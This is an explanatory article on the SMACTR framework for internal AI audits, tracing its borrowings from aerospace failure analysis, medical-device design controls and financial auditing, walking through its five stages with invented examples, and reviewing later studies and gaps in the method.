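# The SMACTR framework for internal AI audits and its borrowings from aerospace, medicine and finance

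## What problem was the framework meant to solve, and what did it borrow?

SMACTR is a procedure for companies to audit their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems before releasing them. The letters stand for its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. At each stage the auditors write or gather documents, called artifacts, which form the basis of an audit report. Raji, Smart and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), presented at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They took much of it from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditing is much older than in AI.

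Nine people wrote the paper, eight of whom listed Google as their employer. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, contributed equally with Google's Andrew Smart and did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition whose partners include Google. In a note on the first page, they ask readers not to take the paper as an official position of the Partnership or any partner organisation, and the proposal did not commit Google to anything.

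### What outside audits could not do

Journalists and academics had by then tested a number of AI products from the outside. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial facial analysis systems and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. (Gebru is also one of the SMACTR paper's nine authors.) Such audits raised public awareness of the problem, but investigators usually examined a product after its launch, when it had already affected the people who used it.

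An outside auditor can typically only send inputs to a system through its programming interface and record the outputs. The training data and the intermediate versions of the model stay with the company, often as trade secrets. So the auditor may be able to show that a system fails for one group of people, but not whether the cause was the choice of dataset, the choice of performance measure or something else. Raji and colleagues warn that once a system is in use, such problems can become difficult or impossible to trace to their source. This is the "accountability gap" of their title. They define accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential effects. An algorithm is neither a moral nor a legal agent, so it cannot be answerable, but the organisation that builds it can be if someone can connect the harm to a decision.

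Companies test their products before launch, but ordinary quality tests don't measure social harm. Raji and colleagues take a comparison from environmental research: a power plant can produce electricity reliably for years, and so pass any check of its output, while its pollution damages the surroundings. Similarly, an AI system can meet its accuracy targets and run without faults but still treat some of its users unfairly. The researchers conclude that a company needs a separate examination for social harm, which can be part of the existing quality process but has a different goal.

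SMACTR is a framework for internal audits. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to rules, standards, plans or procedures. Outsiders carry out an external audit, while a dedicated team of employees carries out an internal one. In SMACTR, that team works alongside product development and finishes before launch. Employees can look at data, models and design documents that outsiders never see, and their findings can still lead the company to change the product or abandon it. However, they share an interest with the organisation they examine. Raji and colleagues present the internal audit as a complement to the external kind, partly because it produces documents that outside auditors could later use. They also expect it to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and regard the slowness as a benefit in an industry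 that releases products quickly.

### AI principles as the standard

An audit for conformance needs criteria to check against, but in 2020 AI had no formal, industry-wide standard. It did have many published principles. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt had counted at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued statements of values for AI, such as keeping systems under human control or avoiding unfair bias. Critics found these statements vague and saw little in them that could hold anyone accountable. Raji and colleagues accept this criticism but still use the principles as a "North Star" for the audit until something firmer exists.

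In conventional engineering, a product fails when it stops doing its job. Under SMACTR, it also fails when it breaks one of the company's declared principles. For example, a recruitment model that works exactly as specified has still failed if it is biased and the company promised to avoid unfair bias. The audit team can then look for such failures with the methods engineers use to find broken parts.

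However, a company that writes its own principles sets the standard it is audited against, and a loosely worded principle is hard to fail. Suppose auditors find that a classifier makes more mistakes for one group than for another. How close must the error rates be before the product can launch? Raji and colleagues raise this question but give no figure. They note that safety engineers usually define a threshold below which a risk is tolerable, and suggest that the field could develop similar thresholds for ethics.

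The framework was also meant to make audit findings credible. Findings depend on human judgement, so a product team that dislikes them can dismiss them as opinion. The authors propose a fixed procedure, drawing on the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people accept an outcome more readily when they think the process behind it was fair and thorough. Their evidence comes mainly from tax. They cite surveys from several countries in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways of getting companies to respect the results and pay in full. Their sources include a 2017 study of perceptions of justice, trust and tax compliance in Malaysia. The parallel is loose, because a tax authority can penalise a company that ignores its findings. An internal audit team has no comparable power over its colleagues, so it would have to rely more on the procedure to persuade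 them. The authors write only that the thoroughness of their process will "hopefully" win the trust of the teams under audit.

### Aerospace: checklists, traceability and failure analysis

The framework borrowed three tools from aerospace because of the industry's safety record. The simplest is the design checklist, a list of questions, unusual cases and known failures that designers work through while they can still change the design. Its weakness is that people tick boxes without thinking, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions. A team can answer "Have you considered ethical risk?" with a tick, but if asked to describe how it assessed ethical risk, it has to write down a process that others can criticise. Raji and colleagues also want each checklist to refer to real failures and to hazards of the system as a whole.

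Traceability means recording how each requirement relates to its source and to the design. For example, a safety rule might require an aircraft to stop within a certain distance even after a hydraulic line fails. Engineers record that rule as the source of a requirement for a second, independent line, and link the requirement to the drawings and to the test that checks it. A later designer who wants to remove the second line to save weight can follow the links back to learn why it is there. An accident investigator can use the same links to find where a decision went wrong.

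This is what is missing in the accountability gap, and it is hard to reproduce in AI. Engineers often cannot establish where all of a large dataset came from. They struggle to interpret a trained model's weights, let alone say which weights satisfy which requirement. A model also blends its data sources, so changing one can alter its behaviour everywhere. Raji and colleagues propose documenting the system's purpose, data and model in writing to catch hazards earlier. These documents can record what people decided and why, but they don't make the link between the weights and the requirements any clearer.

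Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is the most elaborate of the three. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, and engineers have since applied it to the space shuttle and to nuclear power plants. A failure mode is a particular way in which something can go wrong. The analysts list as many as they can find, score each for risk, and deal with the worst first. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide the method into seven steps:

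1. List the functions of a system or component, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, identify the ways in which it could fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the existing controls, meaning the checks that might catch the problem, and score detection from 1 to 10.
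6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

The risk priority number is RPN = S × O × D, where S is severity, O is occurrence and D is difficulty of detection. It runs from 1 to 1,000. The detection score is the confusing one, because it rises as detection gets worse. In the usual convention, according to Quality Magazine, 1 means the control is certain to detect the problem and 10 means it is certain not to.

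Here is an invented example for the front brake of a bicycle, with two failure modes.

| Failure mode | Effect | S | Cause | O | Existing control | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable snaps | Rider cannot stop | 9 | Rust inside the cable's housing | 3 | Mechanic looks the bicycle over | 8 | 216 |
| Pads wear thin | Braking weakens | 5 | Normal use | 8 | Rider hears scraping | 2 | 80 |

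Worn pads are far more common than snapped cables, but the cable ranks first because its rust is hidden, while the rider notices worn pads in time. In an example from ASQ, a manufacturer that packages tablets treated any number above 125 as too high and took action until every failure mode fell below it. By that rule, only the cable needs attention now.

Rismani and colleagues word the detection score the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected, but also state that a higher total means a higher risk. A team that followed this wording literally would give the cable a 3 for detection and the pads a 9, for totals of 81 and 360. It would then spend its effort on the pads, where riders already notice the fault.

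Multiplying the scores can also obscure a severe risk. Suppose the manufacturer fits a rustproof cable and the occurrence score drops from 3 to 1. The risk priority number for a snapped cable falls to 72, below that of the worn pads, though a snapped cable can still kill the rider. The scores are only rankings, but multiplication treats them as measured quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. A separate guide in Quality Magazine calls for special attention to any severity of 9 or 10, and notes that a newer FMEA handbook has replaced the risk priority number with a table of action priorities.

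The results of FMEA also depend heavily on who takes part, since a failure that nobody thinks of never receives a score. ASQ recommends a team drawn from design, manufacturing, testing, maintenance, sales and customer service, among others, and describes the search for failure modes as the most important step. Raji and colleagues therefore want analysts to begin by reviewing published research and existing technical documents, and by interviewing designers, engineers and managers. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI at production scale, so their 2020 recommendation was based on its record with machines and industrial processes.

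### Medical devices: proving that a product suits its use

Quality audits of medical devices go back to a series of disasters in which equipment such as infusion pumps failed or people used it wrongly. Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts that Congress authorised the agency to regulate device design later, in 1990, and that the resulting rule took effect in 1997. The FDA had estimated that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of the voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989. That estimate explains why the agency wanted to inspect how companies design devices as well as how they manufacture them.

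Design controls are the documented procedures a maker uses to show that it has anticipated the risks and that its product meets its intended use. Tartal illustrates them with a device that has to be "portable". The designers turn that word into an input, a requirement that someone can check. They first write 3 pounds, plus or minus 1 kilogram, then fix the mixed units by changing the tolerance to 1 pound. The finished design, called the output, weighs 3.2 pounds. At a review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device with other equipment, so it adds an input requiring the device to fit in a standard emergency bag.

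The team then verifies that the output meets the input, in this case by packing the device into the bag. Next it validates that the device suits its intended use. Coast Guard crews at several locations carry production units in their own bags and report back. Tartal sums up verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". Transfer to manufacturing and control of any later changes come after validation.

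The distinction between verification and validation fits the problem that SMACTR addresses rather well. A model that scores highly on its test data has passed something like verification. A company that stops there has skipped validation, which would check whether the model is right for a particular group of people.

How much control a medical device needs depends on its intended use. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Innolitics' *21 CFR 880.6230* reproduces the federal entry for the tongue depressor, a device "intended to displace the tongue" so that a doctor can examine the area around it. It belongs to Class I, the lowest, and is exempt from nearly all the rules on manufacturing quality if the maker does not sell it as sterile. A deep brain implant belongs to Class III. Raji and colleagues observe that the stated purpose separates a tongue depressor from an ice-lolly stick.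 They apply the same reasoning to software, since one image-recognition algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. US design requirements fit their argument. According to Tartal, these cover every device in Classes II and III but only a few in Class I, including those automated with computer software.

The maker keeps the evidence for all this in a design history file. The file holds records of each stage, from inputs to later changes, and a risk assessment that the maker must update as new hazards emerge. An inspector can use it to reconstruct what the designers knew and when. SMACTR's version is the algorithmic design history file, which collects the documents needed to show that a team developed a system in line with the company's ethical values. The American rules have since dropped the medical term. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments*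 (2024), which took effect in February 2026, adopted an international standard that calls the record a "design and development file" and requires substantially the same contents. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* questions and answers, inspectors can now also read a company's internal audit reports, which the old rules exempted.

The last medical borrowing is a questionnaire from *Structural Vulnerability* (Bourgois et al., 2017), designed to help doctors see how a patient's social position makes illness worse. Doctors already take a "social history", but it tends to cover a narrow range of risky behaviours. The questionnaire extends it to the local hierarchies and power relations around the patient, and to the practical obstacles that keep people from getting care or following a treatment. It is meant to identify patients who would benefit from extra health and social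 services. *Structural Vulnerability* illustrates how a doctor might use the questionnaire with two contrasting cases, but these cannot show that it improves health.

Raji and colleagues want AI developers to make a similar assessment of the people their systems will affect. This is harder for developers than for doctors, who can question their patients. Developers have to anticipate the circumstances of whole populations, and they will never meet most of the people in them.

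### Finance: access to records and people

Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, financial auditors kept using manual methods and audited "around the computer", without looking inside the systems. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation fraud and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put more emphasis on financial reporting and detecting fraud. An outsider who can test an AI product only through its interface is in much the same position as the auditors of the 1950s.

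A modern internal auditor in finance checks whether the organisation has set goals and values, monitors its progress towards them, and keeps its main risks to an acceptable level. An audit against AI principles involves the same kinds of checks. Financial auditors typically have free access to information, records, staff and even outsourced work.

That access rests on a formal grant of authority. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-way Mapping* (2024) sets the profession's 2017 standards beside those that replaced them. Under the 2017 text, a charter approved by the company's board authorises the auditors to see the records, personnel and physical property relevant to their work. Under the 2024 text, senior management should support "unrestricted access" to the same things and to data, and late or withheld information counts as interference. If the head of internal audit cannot settle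 such a dispute with management, it goes to the board.

SMACTR's auditors also need access to the people who built the system, because a team may never have written down why it chose one dataset over another or accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. The auditors can learn the reasons only by interviewing the people who made those choices.

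## What happens at each stage of the audit?

Raji and colleagues explain the procedure through a fictional consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for other firms and tries SMACTR on projects for two clients, also fictional. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. Real tools of this kind help staff decide which calls to a child-protection hotline to investigate. Raji and colleagues call their procedure "validated", but they report no audit of a real system, so the two cases show only how an audit is supposed to run.

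The auditors check both projects against Company X's five AI principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. These are paraphrased from the principles that appear most often in published guidelines. The table shows the main documents at each stage and where they come from.

| Stage | From the auditors | From the product and engineering teams | From both |
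|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment | Product requirements document; statement of AI principles | |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map; interview findings; first FMEA | Existing design records | |
| Artifact Collection | Checklist of required documents | Model cards; datasheets | |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart | | |
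| Reflection | Final risk analysis; summary report | | Remediation plan; contents of the algorithmic design history file |

### Scoping

The auditors first ask why the company wants the system and what effects it expects. The product team gives them a requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors hardly examine the system at this stage. They list its intended uses and look for similar products, from the company or its competitors, that might point to likely harms.

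They then produce two documents. The ethical review covers who the system is likely to affect and whether the idea fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want an internal board to carry it out, like the ethics boards that protect patients in medical research. The review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers, after their first judgement, whether they might later regret it.

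The social impact assessment informs this review. It describes how the system could change people's lives, including their health, property, privacy and community, and rates how severe the harms could be in that setting.

The photo booth's assessment is short because the worst likely outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer. A poor child-abuse screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family. The client can also use this model in many more ways, from only suggesting which reports a social worker should read first to closing some reports without anyone reading them.

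### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out how the system came about. They record who worked on it and in what role, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask, and they review documents from earlier versions. They also interview the people closest to the work. Raji and colleagues call this an ethnographic field study, an attempt to understand how the team really works. They base the need for it on a point made by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that decisions which are each correct in their own limited context can still cause a failure when they interact.

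Interviews can also uncover value judgements behind a system's performance measures. In an invented example for the child-abuse tool, 50 of 1,000 reports involve real abuse, and the team can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Reports flagged | Abuse cases caught | Abuse cases missed | Families flagged wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 48 | 2 | 252 | 74.6% |
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 93.0% |

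The strict setting is more accurate, but it misses eight more abused children than the looser one, which sends investigators to 192 more families without cause. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can settle such a choice without stating the values behind it.

The FMEA also starts during Mapping and gives the auditors a ranked list of failure modes to test later. For the child-abuse tool, the list begins with the two kinds of error in the table. False alarms overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.

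For the smile detector, the auditors find that the booth will work badly for people who don't smile in the expected way. These include some autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling on formal occasions, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. The design would exclude them even if the booth recognised every smile, so an accuracy test would miss the problem.

Outsiders can do little of this work. *Mapping* and *Artifact Collection* depend on "cooperative access" to documents and engineers, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out. That study examined the social network X (unrelated to the fictional Company X) from outside, with only part of its code. The researchers lacked the interviews and internal records a SMACTR team would have had, so they listed the points where they could investigate no further.

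### Artifact Collection

The auditors now gather the documents that the product team should have written during development, using a checklist of what must exist before the review can begin. Documents are often scattered across teams or missing. In some cases the auditors can require the product team to write the missing ones late, or can write them themselves, though a reconstruction may leave out reasons that people have forgotten.

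Two of the documents have standard formats. A model card describes how the developers built a trained model, what they intend it for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet, named after the sheets that electronics makers supply with components, describes how a dataset was collected, whether the collection had an ethical review, and whether the data relates to people.

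For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues reuse the sample model card from the 2019 paper that introduced the format. The card's intended uses include fun applications and finding smiling photos, and it lists detecting emotion as an unsuitable use. The auditors note that someone could still misuse the model by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

The datasheet describes CelebA, the 202,599 face images the fictional team used to train its detector. Raji and colleagues fill it in from published studies. They find the gender labels fairly balanced, at 58.1% female and 42% male, but the ages skewed, with 77.8% of the faces aged 45 or under. They also give the skin tones as 14.2% lighter and 85.8% darker.

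The skin-tone figures are reversed. The source table, in *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), lists 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The gender and age figures match the table, so this looks like a copying error. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) also supports the original figures, as it found that people with light skin were over-represented in CelebAMask-HQ, a dataset drawn from CelebA. The exact percentages are less certain. Merler and colleagues caution that "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing across the datasets in their table, and *FairFace* (2019) notes that lighting strongly affects skin colour in photographs.

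The mistake matters because the audit later recommends adding photos of under-represented groups. In a training set of 10,000 faces with CelebA's true proportions, 1,420 would be darker-skinned and 8,580 lighter-skinned. An engineer who trusted the reversed datasheet would try to balance the set by adding 7,160 lighter-skinned faces. That would reduce the share of darker-skinned faces from 14.2% to about 8.3%, and might make the detector even less reliable for the people the audit was meant to help. The recommendation is still sound, but the engineer needs to add darker-skinned faces.

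The checklist would not catch this error, since it only confirms that a datasheet exists. Someone would have to compare the figures with their source or count a sample of the images.

Raji and colleagues give no model card or datasheet for the child-abuse tool, although a datasheet's questions would matter more there. An agency's past records, for instance, cover only the families that somebody reported. If neighbours or teachers report poor families more readily, a model trained on those records could learn to associate poverty with abuse.

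### Testing

In the testing stage, the auditors run the system, starting with the risks that the FMEA ranked highest. The tests vary widely between products, but the main method is adversarial testing, in which the auditors choose inputs they expect to cause problems. Researchers often use the term for changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model get it wrong. SMACTR's auditors can do that too, but they also test ordinary inputs that might lead to harmful results. They test combinations of characteristics as well, because a model may work tolerably for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall but fail for darker-skinned women.

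For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues suggest "counterfactual" examples designed to confuse the model. An auditor might show it the same smile on a younger and an older face to see whether age alone changes the result. For the child-abuse tool, auditors would test a range of personal profiles and vary details that correlate with race or social class. If a family's risk score rises when only its neighbourhood changes, the model may have learned a biased association.

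The auditors enter the results in the ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial testing, and severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. Failures that are both likely and dangerous take priority. The chart leaves out FMEA's detection score.

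Both projects put the privacy principle at risk, because one uses children's records and the other uses faces, which are biometric data. The smile detector also performs worse for some under-represented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. The case is invented, so no error rates support this finding.

Raji and colleagues do not say how to weigh likelihood against severity, so the rating can hide a severe risk, as the risk priority number can. If the two count equally, a screening tool that rarely misses a child in mortal danger could get the same "mid" rating as a photo booth that often fails to detect a smile.

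Adversarial tests are also a poor guide to how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Auditors who deliberately pick difficult faces will see a higher failure rate than the booth's owner will. If the detector misses 20 of 50 such faces, it won't necessarily miss 40% of customers. To estimate the share of customers it will miss, the auditors would also need to test an ordinary sample of them.

### Reflection and the decision to launch

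The auditors now compare the test results with the expectations from Scoping. They update the FMEA and set out which principles launching the product would jeopardise. They also consider how people will use it in practice, since designers tend to have an idealised system in mind. Users may differ from the people in the training data, or use the system for something its designers never intended.

After the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, auditors and engineers write a remediation plan together. It should reduce the risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". For the smile detector, the plan could include several changes:

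- The engineers train a new version on more varied data, with more faces from the groups that CelebA under-represents.
- The product treats a smile as a pose that suits a photo, without drawing conclusions about the customer's mood.
- The smile trigger is off by default, and customers must give permission on the screen before it starts.
- A privacy notice assures customers that the company stores face data safely and asks for consent.

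If the trigger were off by default and the booth had an ordinary button, it could also serve people who don't want to smile. Raji and colleagues conclude that once Company X meets the conditions, it could confidently approve the product.

However, the retrained detector is a new model that the earlier tests did not cover. More data might improve its performance for one group and worsen it for another. Raji and colleagues do not spell out a second round of tests before launch. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for developers of medical AI, calls for a formal meeting to decide whether the work is "good enough" to deploy. If it isn't, the team sets new metrics and begins another round of assessment.

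The child-abuse tool gets no comparable list of repairs. Company X may stall or cancel the project, and would need to investigate further whether the use is ethical and whether its team could carry out a remediation plan in such a dangerous setting. A better model might make fewer errors of both kinds, but someone would still have to decide how many false accusations to accept to find one more abused child.

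The documents from all five stages go into the algorithmic design history file, which should show that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. For example, someone who wondered why the smile trigger was off by default could trace that choice back to the privacy risk in the chart and the interviews about people who don't smile.

The audit team condenses the design history file into a summary report, which compares the findings with the ethical objectives and any related engineering requirements. Raji and colleagues supply templates for most of the smile detector's documents, but not for the design history file or the summary report, the two that an outside investigator would probably want most.

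### Did Google use it?

Nearly all the paper's authors worked at Google, but the company's published accounts do not show that it ever carried out a SMACTR audit. When VentureBeat reported on the paper in the week of the conference, it mentioned only that Google Cloud used model cards for some of its models.

Google already had its own review process. According to its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), a team that included social scientists, ethicists and lawyers assessed projects against the company's principles, and Google had reviewed hundreds of projects in the past year. Senior experts had authority over launch decisions.

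Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes a similar process in more detail, but its chapter on internal reviews does not mention SMACTR or the five stages. One of its cases, Face Match, resembles the photo booth. The feature lets a smart display recognise members of a household. Google tested it several times for gender and skin-tone bias and left it off by default. A team could easily take those precautions without using SMACTR, and the account gives no error rates from the tests. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) mentions "risk assessment frameworks" and ethics reviews, but these terms are too general to identify a particular method.

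### What the procedure leaves open

SMACTR begins once a company has decided that a system needs an audit. Raji and colleagues deliberately do not cover how to make that decision, and they say a company can use a lighter version if it prefers. Company X could therefore follow the framework for the photo booth and never apply it to the child-abuse tool.

In 2020, Google let any employee request a review and had staff check upcoming projects for signs of higher risk. Sometimes the law determines which systems must be audited. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), so an employer there cannot simply choose not to audit such a tool.

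The lack of a threshold for unequal performance would also cause trouble in the photo-booth case. Suppose the first detector misses 3% of smiles in one group and 9% in another, and retraining reduces the second figure to 5%. The engineers and auditors could reasonably disagree about the result, since the engineers had followed the plan but the booth still worked less well for one group. SMACTR gives them no way to settle the argument unless the company set an acceptable gap before testing began.

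It is also unclear who must act on the findings. Raji and colleagues write that leaders and auditors "can" review the remediation plan to inform the launch decision, but they don't name anyone who must approve the plan or check that the engineers carried it out. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* cites advice from the Software Alliance, a trade association, that company leaders should be accountable for "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems. At Google, difficult cases went to a council of senior executives that could change or stop a project. SMACTR's auditors can recommend cancelling the child-abuse screening tool, but the framework doesn't oblige anyone at Company X to follow their advice.

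## Do the borrowed methods work on AI systems?

Raji and colleagues concede that AI teams work differently from the engineers who developed these tools. Makers of aircraft and medical devices work from written requirements, and they keep records even when they use faster, more flexible methods. AI teams usually build a version, test it, change it and test it again. They may never write down their requirements, so an auditor who finds a harmful output may have no written requirement to trace it back to.

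AI models are also hard to repair one part at a time, because a change to the data can alter a model's behaviour everywhere. Raji and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Change Anything Change Everything", a phrase from earlier research on machine learning. A mechanic who fits a rustproof bicycle cable only needs to rescore the cable's risks, but retraining a model could put its whole FMEA out of date. If the company trains later versions on data from its users, the model will keep changing after the audit.

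### Safety targets and the risk of disaster

In aerospace, the standard for a critical system is at most one failure in a billion hours of use. A system that failed at exactly that rate would have a 50% chance of failing within about 79,000 years of non-stop use. Engineers can work towards such a target because they agree on what a failure is and can count the hours.

There is no agreed limit on social harm, and it isn't clear what unit a limit would use. For the child-abuse screening tool, a limit could apply to each report, each family or each year. It also isn't clear whether a missed case should count the same as a family that the authorities wrongly separated.

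Raji and colleagues also argue that "we can never be satisfied with safety standards", because small risks add up. They write that if the sum of these risks grows without limit, the probability of catastrophe goes to one. They base this on the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory.

- If p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite total, then with probability 1 there will be only a finite number of disasters, and perhaps none.
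- If the total is infinite and the years are independent of one another, then with probability 1 disasters will keep happening forever.

The table compares three risks that all start at 1% in the first year, assuming that the years are independent.

| Risk in year n | Total over all years | Chance of a disaster within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | Infinite | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
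| 1% divided by n | Infinite | 2.9% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for n years is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If the risk halves every year, the chance of a disaster at any time in the future is just under 2%, even though the risk never disappears. In the middle row, the risk falls too slowly, so a disaster is still certain in the long run, but it would take more than 10²⁹ years to become more likely than not.

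Raji and colleagues don't mention the independence condition, which matters for AI because copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a company has 1,000 photo booths, each with a 1% chance of failing badly. If the failures are independent, at least one booth will almost certainly fail. But if every booth runs the same model, and 1% is the chance that this model has a hidden flaw, there is a 99% chance that no booth fails and a 1% chance that all do. Adding booths would increase the sum of the risks without limit, but the chance of any failure would stay at 1%.

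The lemmas support the authors' call for continuous work to reduce risk, because a risk that stays constant will eventually cause harm if the system runs for long enough. They don't prove that every safety standard is inadequate. The need for continuous work is a difficulty for SMACTR, whose audit ends before launch. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could also run adversarial tests on products already in use, but none of the five stages requires it.

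### First impressions from practitioners

Andrew Smart, who shared first authorship of the SMACTR paper, later co-wrote two studies of safety engineering for AI. Both covered FMEA and a newer method called system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. With STPA, analysts look for unsafe interactions, which can occur even when every part works as designed. The method has four steps, shown here with an invented example for the child-abuse screening tool:

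1. Identify the losses to prevent, such as a child's injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what feedback comes back. Here, a supervisor reads the tool's risk scores and tells social workers which reports to investigate, and the social workers report what they find.
3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong or badly timed. The supervisor might close a report that needed a visit.
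4. Work out how that could happen. Perhaps the tool scores a report when the first call comes in, a teacher calls with more details the next day, and nobody asks for a new score.

In this example, the tool scored the information it had and the supervisor followed the score, so nothing broke. An FMEA that examined only the tool could easily miss the problem.

For the first study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for about ten. No participant was an expert in safety engineering. The study therefore records first impressions and can't show whether either method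 finds real faults.

The participants strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure, but they noticed that FMEA gives analysts no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. One researcher called it "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance", and many thought analysts would need to combine it with a deep understanding of the relevant social issues. STPA includes people from the start, but an ethicist warned that analysts would have to replace social phenomena with simplified proxies.

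General-purpose models were harder to analyze. A team can list the functions of a smile detector, but participants asked how either method would work for a large language model or image generator, which has many possible uses or none in particular. One researcher said that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries. FMEA also requires an occurrence score for each failure, but another researcher pointed out that assessors may not know whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely.

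Participants also doubted that their companies would accommodate the methods. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but where these were "opt-in", only some projects went through them. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and an ethics analyst said that reviews "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch".

Rismani and colleagues concluded that the methods were promising but would not be enough. Neither method can settle whether a technology should exist. For instance, FMEA might slightly improve the safety of software that classifies people by gender, but it would not answer the objection that nobody should automate that judgement. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller, more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

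### A trial on an image generator

The second study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied the methods to a text-to-image system, which produces pictures from written prompts. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. They then carried out one FMEA and one STPA on each of three parts of the process: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its safety filters, and using the finished product to make a film storyboard.

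| Part of the process | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text also removes new English words |
| Adding safety filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 | The film-maker can't enter a prompt because the system blocks its words |

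Deleting the English words is a technical choice that can cause social harm. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without them may be less useful to artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues believed that this problem had not been widely discussed before. They judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications, although they had not adapted the standard FMEA procedure to look for such harms.

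STPA also uncovered problems between teams. In one scenario, the ethics team sent its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In another, the product team never saw the results from the filter that checked finished images, so it could not use them to adjust the model. An auditor who only tested the model's outputs might notice bad images but would not learn about the missing feedback.

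This is better evidence than the interviews, but it doesn't show how well the methods work. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and nobody spent the same time looking for problems without FMEA or STPA. The structure of the methods may have helped, or the author may just have had enough time to think. The researchers compared their findings with published work but did not test whether the predicted failures occurred in a real product, so a predicted failure missing from the literature could have been a discovery or a mistake.

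The trial also avoided the hardest technical problem, entanglement. Rismani and colleagues analysed the processes around the image model but treated the model itself as a single unit, because they found its architecture difficult to divide into components. They present this as an advantage, since a team can look for risks without understanding the model in detail.

### The hip-fracture audit

Medical researchers soon adapted SMACTR, which had itself borrowed from medicine. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) keeps the five stages but changes what happens in them. Scoping covers the tool's intended use and intended effect on patients' health. In Mapping, auditors map the whole clinical task as well as the AI system, to see what might cause an error and who might catch it. Testing includes a review of every known error to see whether they have anything in common.

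The medical version also fills two of the gaps in the original. A hospital can set a minimum level of performance in advance and withdraw the tool immediately if its performance falls below that level. After finishing the first audit, the auditors plan another.

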